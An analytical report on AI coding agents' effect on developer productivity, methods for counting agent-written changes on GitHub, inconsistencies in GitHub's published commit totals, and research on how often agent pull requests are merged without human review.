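*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies individual developers instead of companies. It combines public GitHub data with Microsoft's internal usage records for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. The combined data show when each developer first used each of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer (such as Claude Code), and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

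The researchers matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, but in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers also ran the same test on coding tools that don't use AI, to check that starting any new tool did not produce the same effect. The comparison can still be misleading if developers adopt an agent just as they begin a project that would have kept them busy anyway. Matching on activity around the adoption date reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

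The table sets their estimates beside Chen and Stratton's. A value of 1 means no change.

| Measure | Developers using all three kinds of tool (Demirer and colleagues) | Companies after adopting agents (Chen and Stratton) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 1.30 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | Not reported |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Not reported |
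| Releases | 1.3 | Not reported |
| Completed features | Not measured | No significant change |

The estimates for lines of code differ widely, partly because Demirer and colleagues followed people who had started using the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over whole companies. Work in public repositories also differs from work at a company, where more colleagues may have to agree to a change. A few developers who let agents generate enormous amounts of code could also raise the average.

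Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak-link" model. At each stage, people have to add their own effort to what the previous stage produced, for example by reviewing code before they merge it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In its standard form, with that elasticity, the model is

Y = [a·X⁻³ + (1 − a)·H⁻³]^(−1/3)

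where Y is the output of a stage, X is the material from the stage before, H is human effort, and a sets their relative weight. Suppose the weights are equal and human effort stays fixed. Doubling the supply of code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

The blogger muratbuffalo (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, objects that economists are imposing a tidy hierarchy on messy work, and recasts the result using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take. By this rule, developers would produce 30% more releases if coding had taken 23% of their time and AI had cut that time to zero. This simpler calculation is easier to check against a developer's working week, but it assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, and Chen and Stratton's figures on review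 suggest that it takes longer.

Neither calculation shows that people are the only bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues derived the 0.25 from the decline between stages, but worthless extra code would also produce a decline. In their estimates, lines rise to 17.3 times their earlier level but commits to only 2.8 times, so most of the gain disappears before anyone has opened a pull request, and slow reviewers can't be the cause. A better explanation is that each commit contains far more code, much of it unnecessarily long or of little value. Review and other human work are more plausible causes of the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases.

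Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, because developers decide when to publish them and how much to include. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new applications did not attract even a modest number of users.

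Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the extra applications are poor or users haven't found them yet. Demand for applications is also limited. A good new calendar may take users from an older one, so flat total use is weaker evidence of wasted work than flat output inside a company would be.

The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, so its results may not apply to most of the code at Google or Anthropic.

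### What the studies could have missed

Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before the steepest rise in agent activity on GitHub. Much of their evidence therefore comes from older models and from companies still learning to use agents. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the gains followed the release of major new models.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, gives another reason to think that studies lag behind the tools. In its earlier randomised trial, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. By February 2026, it considered its newer data unreliable because more developers were refusing to join a study that might require them to work without AI. They may be the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the data probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. It also thought AI was probably speeding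 developers up more than before.

But faster coding only partly answers the objection, because Chen and Stratton had already found an increase in code without an increase in completed features. To increase completed features, newer agents would have to write code that needs fewer corrections or take over much of the review. Chen and Stratton accept that better code could relieve the bottleneck, but they saw no such improvement in their data.

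Companies may also need time to reorganise. The Substack writer aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points to the "productivity J-curve" that economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe. When companies adopt a major new technology, their measured productivity often falls at first because they put effort into training and reorganising, then rises later. The increase in reviewing staff fits this account, but it fits equally well with a lasting need for more people to check AI's code. Only later data can show which explanation is right.

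The strongest reply is that tickets may not capture all the work. A developer who fixes a small fault with an agent in ten minutes may never open a ticket for it, and Anthropic's 800 fixes for a single class of errors might appear as one ticket or none. Jellyfish suggests that teams may spend the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, and that cautious companies may keep AI away from important features. Chen and Stratton found that tasks did not grow in size or complexity, which counters the claim that each ticket now covers more work but doesn't account for work outside the tickets. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove zero effect, since completed features may have increased by an amount too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

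Even after these allowances, AI's share of code can be very high while the gain in finished software is small. Suppose a developer's code output rises to 17.3 times its previous level, as in Demirer and colleagues' estimate, while the amount written by hand stays the same. AI then writes 94% of the code, but the developer publishes 30% more releases. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits. It attributed 29% of Python functions in the United States to AI and estimated that this had increased developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. Contributions measure activity, so the gain in finished software could be even smaller.

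AI can write a high share of a company's code without the total growing much. A company that used to write 100 lines a day by hand might now produce 130, of which people write 13. AI's share is then 90%, but the company may still complete the same number of features. The company's gain depends on how its engineers use the time they no longer spend typing. In Chen and Stratton's data, more of them review code.

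## How many code changes on GitHub come from agents

The companies' percentages come from internal records that outsiders can't check, but anyone can search the history of GitHub's public repositories for changes that agents made. In late 2026, about a fifth of public pull requests showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub, which can also count private repositories, puts the share of all pull requests at more than 40%. The known share of commits is much lower, but those counts are older. All these figures depend on recognising an agent's work, and some agents leave no sign of it.

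### Recognising an agent's work

Some agents, including Copilot's cloud agent, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin, open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so a search for the bot's name finds every public one. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of agents' pull requests, treats its counts for these three as exact. This method fails for agents that run on a developer's machine and use the developer's login.

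Those agents often leave a co-author line instead. By default, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a line naming Claude as co-author. A developer can turn this off or delete the line, and it can disappear when someone rewrites the message during a squash merge. The line is the same whether Claude wrote the whole change or corrected one word of it.

Branch names also help identify agents' work. An agent that creates its own side branch often gives it a standard prefix, such as "codex/" for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The prefix identifies the agent even if the pull request belongs to a person's account. But the prefix is missing if the developer renames the branch or asks the agent to work on an existing one, and it remains even if a person later rewrites all the code.

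Many projects also contain configuration files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for agents on how to build the software and what style to follow. Such a file shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent, perhaps only for a brief experiment, but it doesn't identify which commits, if any, an agent wrote. Some developers keep these instructions on their own machines, so they may use agents heavily on a project that has no such file.

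A classifier doesn't need any of these marks. It learns from examples of human and AI-written code, then judges which of the two a new piece of code resembles. It can therefore find text from autocomplete or a chatbot, which normally leaves no trace in a repository, but it can't tell that text apart from an agent's. It also makes mistakes in both directions. If AI wrote a share p of the functions, and the classifier catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the share it flags is

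q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Researchers who know s and f can calculate the AI-written share, p, from the flagged share, q, as p = (q − f) / (s − f). Suppose a classifier catches 80% of AI-written functions (s) and wrongly flags 5% of human ones (f). If AI wrote 10% of the functions, the classifier flags 12.5%, and the formula correctly gives 10%. But newer models may write code that looks more human. If the classifier catches only 50% of their functions, it flags 9.5%, and the formula gives 6% instead of 10% if researchers still use 80% for s.

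Counts based on marks have a simpler bias. If agents make a share p of all changes, a share d of those carry a recognisable mark, and hardly any human changes do, the marked share is about d × p. A count of 20% could mean that agents made 20% of the changes and marked all of them, or that they made 40% and marked half. Most published counts are therefore lower bounds. Growth in these counts can also mislead, because an agent's count can jump when its company starts adding co-author lines by default, even if people use the agent no more than before.

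The best signal of an agent's activity can also change. Amplifying now estimates Codex's activity from the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens, and reports that an older signal, from before November 2025, gives similar results. This method can miss pull requests containing code that Codex wrote on someone's laptop.

### Counts from public repositories

In 2025, researchers assembled AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. They found the pull requests by looking for marks that identify each agent's work. Agents were already submitting a very large number of changes, but the dataset can't be used to calculate their share of all changes because it doesn't count everything that people submitted.

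Codex also opened about 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, while Claude Code opened only about 5,000. Between May and October 2026, Amplifying counted an average of 90,516 pull requests from Claude Code each weekday and 28,227 from Codex. Findings from AIDev are therefore good evidence about Codex in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about the agents that opened most pull requests a year later.

Other researchers counted projects instead of changes. On 21 February 2026, between 22.2% and 28.7% of a sample of 128,018 GitHub projects showed signs of agent use. About 12% had files that agents leave or read, and the researchers found more projects through marks on commits and pull requests. This measures how widely agents have spread across projects, so a project where an agent wrote one commit in a thousand can count as much as one where it wrote them all.

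Agents' share of commits was far smaller. In the same month SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, estimated that Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits. Paul Kinlan, who works on Google's Chrome browser, estimated that agents made 0.7% of weekly public commits in September 2025 and 4.5% in March 2026, a share that doubled about every two and a quarter months. The two estimates are close enough for both to be credible.

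SemiAnalysis also forecast that Claude Code would reach 20% of commits by the end of 2026. That required a fivefold rise in about ten months, slower growth than Kinlan had just recorded. Recent data are lacking for commits but available for pull requests. Independent sampling in November and December 2026 found agents' marks on about 18–21% of public pull requests. Claude Code opened about 65% of the weekday pull requests in Amplifying's index. If its share of the marked pull requests in the sample was the same, it opened about 12–14% of all public pull requests, well short of the 20% forecast for commits.

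The forecast seems too high for pull requests but remains untested for commits. Claude Code could have a larger share of commits than of pull requests, either because developers working alone often commit straight to the main branch without opening a pull request, or because an agent's pull request may contain more commits than a person's. Claude Code's unmarked work would also raise the true figure.

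AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) measures the share of pull requests that name an agent as co-author across a million repositories of what AI World considers critical open-source software. That share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, so established projects were taking in agents' work too. This method would miss an agent whose only trace was its branch name.

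Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published another count in its *AI Diffusion* report. According to ETN's *Microsoftin data*, the number of pull requests linked to agents grew 28-fold in ten months, from 83,000 to 2.3 million. The starting number was low because several of the main agents had only just appeared.

The classifier study by Daniotti and colleagues in *Science* attributed 29% of Python functions in the United States to AI. That is more than six times Kinlan's figure for March 2026, even though the study's data end in 2024, but the two methods count different things. Claude Code wasn't available to most people in 2024, so the classifier must have found mainly code from autocomplete and chatbots, which Kinlan's method could not detect. Some of the later growth in marked commits may also come from developers who already used AI and switched to a tool that leaves a mark. In that case,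 agents' share can rise quickly while AI's share of the code rises much less.

### GitHub's count of all pull requests

@IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, gives a detailed account of the October 2026 edition of *Octoverse*, GitHub's annual report on activity across its platform. Agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. They started about 110 million in September, roughly six times as many as in March. GitHub left out spam, its own staff and the bots it could identify. Excluding the bots probably makes little difference. Dependabot, a widely used bot that updates the outside components in a project, had slightly more than 30 million pull requests merged in the whole year, and its monthly average equals about 1% of all pull requests started in September.

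GitHub's figures are consistent with an earlier press report. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub'ı vurdu* (2026), citing The Information, gives about 4 million agent pull requests for September 2025 and more than 17 million for March 2026. With the later figure included, agent pull requests grew about 27-fold in a year.

If 110 million was 40% of the September total, there were 275 million pull requests altogether, and 165 million did not start with an agent as far as GitHub could tell. The same method gives about 90 million for March, so pull requests without a detected agent may have risen by more than 80% in six months (less if agents' share was well above 40%). Developers may have produced more with autocomplete, or companies may have added other kinds of automation. Some of the increase was probably also agents' work that GitHub failed to detect. If all of it was, agents started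 about two thirds of September's pull requests. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how far above 40% agents' share could be.

According to @IT, about 87% of agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Among Jellyfish's customers, the median agent pull request changed only one file. Those customers are companies with existing products, while GitHub's figures also include people who ask an agent to build something from scratch, which creates many files at once.

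GitHub counts a pull request as the agent's if an agent wrote the first draft, even if a developer then rewrites most of it. When a person opens a pull request and then asks an agent to replace the contents, GitHub doesn't count it as the agent's, though the agent wrote nearly all the code. The share of code that agents wrote could therefore be higher or lower than the 40%.

GitHub's figures could be correct whether AI wrote 30% or 80% of new code on the platform, so they don't show whether AI writes most of it. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) treats them as if they did, asking whether AI now makes most code and replying that "we now have exact figures behind that statement".

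### Why the public share is lower

The main counts differ in what they measure and where.

| Count | Date | What it measures | Repositories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 128,018 projects | February 2026 | Projects with signs of agent use | GitHub sample | 22.2–28.7% |
| SemiAnalysis | February 2026 | Commits by Claude Code | Public | 4% |
| Kinlan | March 2026 | Commits by agents | Public | 4.5% |
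| @IT, on *Octoverse* | March 2026 | Pull requests started by agents | All | 17% |
| AI World | May 2026 | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | One million open-source | 10% |
| @IT, on *Octoverse* | September 2026 | Pull requests started by agents | All | Over 40% |
| Independent sampling | November–December 2026 | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Public | About 18–21% |

In March, agents accounted for about 4.5% of public commits but 17% of all pull requests. Part of the difference arises because many commits never go through a pull request, such as those from students saving their exercises or scripts storing new weather data every hour. Agents do proportionally more of their work in pull requests because several of them open one automatically when they finish a task.

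Both figures for late 2026 refer to pull requests, so a difference in units can't explain the gap between them. Private repositories probably account for much of it. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), public repositories received 18.5% of all contributions, which include pushes, pull requests, reviews and comments. If they also received 18.5% of pull requests, and agents started 20% of those, agents would have to start about 45% of pull requests in private repositories to reach 40% overall. That is plausible, since companies pay for many agent subscriptions and their employees mostly work in private repositories.

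GitHub may also recognise agents that outsiders can't. It runs Copilot's cloud agent on its own servers and knows which applications connect to its platform, while outside researchers can see only the traces an agent leaves on the finished pull request. The published data don't show how much of the gap comes from better detection and how much from heavier use in private repositories.

Outsiders can see only a small share of the agent pull requests that GitHub counts. The six agents in Amplifying's index opened about 138,000 public pull requests on an average weekday between May and October. GitHub counted 110 million agent pull requests in September, or about 3.7 million a day. Even if the index had reached twice its average by September, it would have included fewer than one in ten of them. Studies of public repositories can examine individual changes in detail, but most of the agents' work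 is outside those repositories.

The share is much lower still in some public samples. In GitHub's sample of public repositories, agents opened from under 3% to about 9% of pull requests, depending on the industry. The sample includes repositories created as early as 2022, so if it includes their older pull requests, many were opened before agents existed.

### Two totals for 2025

GitHub has published two very different commit counts for 2025, so claims about growth since then lack a reliable starting point. Its 2025 report gives nearly 1 billion commits. Its 2026 report gives 12.9 billion, according to a table in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026).

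Part of the gap comes from a mix-up between commits and pushes. A push uploads commits to GitHub, and one push can contain several commits. A GitHub blog post calls the same 986 million "code pushes" in its title and commits in its text. The figure counts pushes, since the 2025 report gives a monthly average of 82.19 million pushes, which comes to 986 million over twelve months.

| Activity in 2025 | 2025 report | 2026 report | Ratio |
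|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 986 million | 6.7 billion | 6.8 |
| Commits | 986 million (in fact pushes) | 12.9 billion | 13.1 |
| Merged pull requests | 518.7 million | 538 million | 1.04 |

The newer report has almost two commits for every push, so the wrong label explains a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 6.8 almost certainly comes from private repositories. GitHub wrote in the 2025 report that its figures covered only public activity unless it said otherwise. It also counted 1.12 billion public contributions of all kinds, including pushes. That total is large enough to include the 986 million pushes but not 6.7 billion.

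Merged pull requests differ by only 4% between the reports, which is consistent with this explanation because the 2025 report must already have included private ones. According to that report, developers created 47.5 million pull requests a month, or 570 million a year. Together with the 986 million pushes, that makes about 1.56 billion, well over the 1.12 billion public contributions. GitHub evidently counted pull requests from all repositories but pushes only from public ones. The 4% difference could come from the dates, since one report's year ends in August and the other's in September.

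Microsoft's figures support the same reading. According to ETN, developers made 213 million pushes in the first quarter of 2025, or 71 million a month. That is close to the 82 million in the 2025 report and far below the 560 million a month that 6.7 billion a year implies. GitHub does not appear to have explained the change, so this reading is still an inference, though few other explanations fit the numbers.

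*Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives a third total, close to 5 billion commits for 2025, using data from GitHub. WIPO was studying the geography of software, so it may have left out commits that it couldn't assign to a country.

### What happened to the 14-fold growth

In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that the platform had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). DonanımHaber reported this as a 14-fold increase in a year.

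The comparison appears to be between commits in all repositories and pushes in public ones. The later total of 12.9 billion gives a weekly average for 2025 of about 248 million. Daigle's figure of 275 million is 11% higher, so nearly all of the apparent growth came from comparing two different measures.

Daigle added that growth wouldn't stay linear, and he was right. Under30CEO's table lists 34.3 billion commits for the twelve months to September 2026, 2.7 times the previous year's total. Pushes grew by the same factor, and merged pull requests by a factor of 2.4. All three had grown by about 30% the year before. Comparing the new commit total with the old figure of 1 billion would overstate the growth as 34-fold.

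The monthly commit counts that Tom's Hardware compares don't fit GitHub's annual total, though all of them come from GitHub. The counts are 1.4 billion in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, which would mean that activity grew 2.5-fold in one month. GitHub (2026) described 1.4 billion as the peak in the spring, so no month from October to April should be higher. Even if all seven of those months had reached 1.4 billion, and May, June and July had matched August's 2.9 billion, the year including September would total only 28.8 billion, 5.5 billion less than GitHub reported.

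At least one of the monthly figures must therefore use a different base, perhaps excluding some repositories or automated activity. The 11% for Daigle's figure is uncertain for the same reason, since his weekly count may have been narrower than the later annual one. GitHub's comparison of September 2026 with September 2025 is safer. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Pushes grew 4.9-fold and merged pull requests nearly fourfold.

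GitHub's capacity plans and a long outage are further evidence that the growth is real and not the result of a change in definitions. In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for 30 times its existing scale. In August, Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reported an outage of more than seven hours, which GitHub blamed on a new traffic peak.

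Agents probably caused much of the increase, but the main evidence is the timing. Activity began rising in January and surged around June, as models improved and developers began running agents in the cloud for days at a time. @IT also reports that new repositories with an agent configuration file had eight times as many commits as those without one. That comparison exaggerates the effect of agents, because many repositories are abandoned after a few commits, and somebody who writes instructions for an agent probably expects to do more work than that.

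### Where the new commits went

About 55% of commits since June 2026 went to new repositories. Many new repositories are prototypes, personal tools or exercises that may never have a user other than their creator. Agents' commits to such projects add to GitHub's totals but have almost no effect on the software that banks or hospitals run. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the app stores, where the number of new applications rose sharply but their total use did not.

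Developers who pushed code during the year had used GitHub for an average of 36 months, so they weren't mostly beginners. Many of the new repositories may belong to experienced programmers trying out ideas they previously wouldn't have had time to build. Some will be serious products, since these also start as new repositories.

Older repositories also received many more commits. If September followed the pattern since June, about 45% of its 7.38 billion commits, or 3.3 billion, went to repositories that weren't new. In September 2025, all of GitHub had fewer than 1.5 billion commits. Even if all of those went to older repositories, commits to older repositories must have at least doubled in a year.

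Developers were already using agents in established projects before the surge. In the 2025 report, GitHub found that repositories with at least one pull request from Copilot's coding agent tended to be older, larger and more popular than a random sample of other repositories. That comparison covered only early users of one company's agent. GitHub's 55% counts commits, not pull requests, so agents' share of pull requests in older repositories could be well above or below the platform-wide 40%.

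## How much agent-written code is merged without human review

GitHub's totals count the changes agents propose but don't show who reviewed the code before it was merged. In one large public sample, more than half of the ag's pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no visible review by a person. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about one in eight, slightly below the rate for changes that people wrote. Often, though, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent for the work. Whether that developer counts as a reviewer affects the unreviewed share as much as the decline over time does.

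### Three levels of review

A merged change has no recorded human review if no person left a review or comment on it in the repository's history. It has review only by the invoking developer if the only person who commented on or approved it is the one who gave the agent its task. Independent human review requires a comment or approval from someone other than that developer.

The developer who asked an agent for a change can be a good reviewer of it, because they know what it is for and, unlike an ordinary author, didn't write the code. But if they misunderstood the problem when they wrote the request, they will probably judge the result by the same misunderstanding. A second person may notice that the request was wrong.

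A person may have checked the code even if no review was recorded. The developer may have approved every edit before the pull request was opened, or colleagues may have agreed on the change in a chat. People who maintain a project alone have little reason to write review comments to themselves.

An "lgtm" comment doesn't prove that somebody reviewed the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) first tried to separate such remarks from real feedback. Their annotators disagreed so often that the researchers dropped the distinction and counted "lgtm", "done" and "thanks" as human review, along with detailed criticism of the code.

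### What the public record contains

Duma's team examined 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all opened by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). They found no recorded review by a person or a machine on 61.4% of them. AI alone reviewed 58.8% of the rest. People helped review the remaining 5,350, or 15.9% of the total.

The same study compared agents with people in the repositories where the dataset has pull requests from both. Each percentage in the table is a share of all pull requests in its column.

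| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, repositories with both | People, repositories with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed only by people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

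Much of the low overall figure of 15.9% comes from which repositories use agents, and less from how reviewers react to agents' work. In the repositories with both kinds of author, people took part in almost the same share of agents' pull requests as of each other's. Subtracting those repositories from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests. People took part in only 10.2% of these, and 74.4% had no recorded review. The other repositories may have fewer people available to review anything, but Duma and colleagues did not adjust for project size or the size of the changes.

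About 69% of the pull requests that people wrote also had no recorded human participation, so a high figure for agents doesn't by itself show that review standards have fallen.

The content of human comments did depend on whether an agent or a person wrote the pull request. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's. Without those instructions and commands to automated tools, agnts' pull requests averaged 0.43 human comments each and people's averaged 0.74. A person may appear in the record of an agent's pull request only because they told the agent to try again. That person has probably looked at the result but hasn't necessarily read the code.

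### From proposed changes to merged ones

These shares include pull requests that projects rejected. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging, and left 6.9% open.

Together, the two studies imply that at least 78% of merged changes had no recorded comment from a person. Projects merged about 24,000 of the pull requests, and people took part in only 5,350 of all those opened. Even if projects merged all 5,350, people took part in at most 22% of the merged changes. A similar calculation puts the share of merged changes with no recorded review by either people or AI between 46% and 86%.

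The true figure is hard to place within that range. Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging, which would make unreviewed changes rarer among those merged. But that result accounts for which agent wrote each change, and the pattern may not hold across all agents combined because of Codex. Projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's, and decided on half of Codex's in under an hour. Many of those quick merges may have had no review.

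*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 merged agent pull requests, or 22%. If AI wrote some of those comments, people may have commented on even fewer pull requests.

Duma's team counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, so the 78% may include pull requests that a colleague read and approved without writing anything. The figure also covers mid-2025, when many projects were trying agents for the first time.

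### Review became more common after mid-2025

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed a wider range of projects for longer. They sampled 3,000 public repositories that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved 2,860 of them. The histories contain more than 2.5 million pull requests and run to February 2026.

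Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. For pull requests that people wrote, it stayed near 14%. The median time from opening to merging rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours in early 2026 for agents' merged pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's.

Unreviewed merging was concentrated in a minority of projects. In every month, the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Among projects with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Some maintainers may have tried merging agents' work without review and then decided against it.

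The fall could also have causes that have little to do with caution. Codex opened most of the pull requests in AIDev, and projects merged its work quickly. If Codex was similarly common among the early pull requests in this sample, a shift to other agents would raise the review rate even if no project changed its habits. Developers may also have begun to give agents more instructions in pull request comments. The study counts a pull request as reviewed even when its author is the only person in the discussion, so these comments could be enough to make it count as reviewed.

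Some evidence supports this second explanation. Independent review became only modestly more common over the period. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the shift came from people looking at changes that would previously have gone unreviewed, and less of it from additional people joining existing reviews.

The share of changes that no person reviewed also depended on the type of change. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, people had not reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes that people wrote, the rate ranged only from 8% to 14% across types. Agarwal's team infers that maintainers choose which agent changes to read based on how risky they seem.

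Leaving tests unreviewed is a sensible way to use limited time, but it is riskier than it looks. Users never run the tests, so a bad one can't break the product directly. It can still let a later bad change pass, and on a project that merges automatically when the tests succeed, the tests may be the only check left. If agents write both the code and the tests, and people don't review the tests, perhaps nobody has verified what the tests check.

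### Whether the invoking developer counts

Agarwal's team also sorted merged changes by who took part in the discussion. The figures below are averages across projects, so a small project counts as much as a large one, and they cover the whole period, including the early months with little review. For both reasons, the share without human review is higher than the 12% and 14% for February 2026.

| People who took part | Agents' changes | People's changes |
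|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the invoking developer | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If we treat the agent as a tool and the developer who invoked it as the author, the last two rows measure independent review. It covers 25.4% of agents' changes, about half the 48.0% rate for people's changes.

If we treat the agent as the author, the developer who asked for the change is reviewing someone else's code, so the 40.1% counts as independent review. The share of changes that get independent review is then 65.5% for agents and still 48.0% for people. Counted this way, the same data suggest that agents' work gets more scrutiny than people's.

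The first reading fits the purpose of independent review better. Teams ask for a second person partly so that somebody without a stake in the change can object to it, and the developer who requested the change has a stake in it. GitHub's rules for Copilot are consistent with this reading, since the approval of the developer who assigned the task doesn't count towards the required number of approvals.

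Still, the second reading is right that an agent's change with no human review may have had no human attention at all, whereas a person who writes a change by hand has thought about every line. In the top row of the table, at least one person therefore understood each of the 30.5% of people's changes that nobody else discussed, but this may not be true of some of the agents' 34.5%. By the same logic, if the developer who invoked the agent reads its change carefully, the change has only had as much human attention as a handwritten one that no one reviewed.

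Researchers also have trouble identifying the developer who invoked the agent, because some agents open pull requests from a bot account and others from the developer's own account. If a study only compares the account that opened a pull request with the account that reviewed it, a developer who reviews a pull request from an agent they invoked counts as the author when they use Claude Code and as an independent reviewer when they use Copilot.

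Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, tried to correct for this by searching each bot's pull requests for the person behind them. One rule marked anyone assigned to the pull request, named in a "Requested by" line, or involved in a review request. This rule was too broad, because it also marked colleagues who had only been asked to review. A narrower rule that left out review requests marked 29% fewer comments. No such rule can be exact, so figures for independent review of bot-opened changes are probably somewhat too high.

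### One developer for most agent changes

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, asked how many people handled each agent's pull request. They took 25,264 pull requests from Copilot, Codex and Claude Code that projects had merged or closed between May and July 2025, again from AIDev's popular repositories. In 78.9% of them, one developer both reviewed the change and committed code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the agent's work and committed nothing. More than one person was involved in only 11.3%. (The study's count for the largest group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the total and not 78.9%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

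This seems to contradict Duma's finding that most agent pull requests from the same dataset had no review, but the two studies use different definitions. Raida and Hou have no category for pull requests without a reviewer, and they count anyone who merged or closed a pull request as a human participant. Suppose a developer asks Codex for a change, reads the result and merges it without commenting. Duma would count the change as unreviewed, while Raida and Hou would count it as overseen by one person. Neither classification would change if the developer had merged it without reading it.

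The 78.9% may also overstate how often developers rewrote the agent's code. The study treats a commit as human unless its author, committer or message contains an agent's name or another sign of automation, so it attributes an agent's unmarked commits to the developer. The finding that one human account handled most changes is more reliable than the finding that its owner modified them.

Many of the agents' changes come from projects with few other people who could review them. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests in the three months, compared with 5.6 for medium-sized projects and 6.7 for large ones. A few very active projects account for the high average, since the median in every size group was one or two. Raida told Help Net Security, in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that even small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests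 mostly used a single reviewer.

She also said that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that involved several. Additional reviewers therefore did not make rejection noticeably more likely, though the two groups reviewed different work. Pull requests with one reviewer most often added features, while those with several most often fixed bugs. The merge rates also don't reflect any improvements that the additional reviewers requested.

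*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that do AI research and development. It counts a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author submitted a formal review, which is a stricter test than requiring a comment. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, a share that has hardly changed since early 2024, when the researchers detected no agent use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Here too, a few prolific submitters appear to explain the gap.

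The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so that people with hundreds of pull requests no longer dominated them. For most contributors to these projects, using AI seems to have made little difference to whether a colleague reviewed their work. The review rate did fall for "fleet operators", the group with extremely high output. Colleagues reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, already a smaller share than for other contributors, and the rate fell below 30% once the group had agents.

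### Individual reviewers approve more readily

A rising review rate would mean little if reviewers had stopped paying attention. To check for this, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. The study split each person's reviews, 11,429 in total, into an earlier and a later half.

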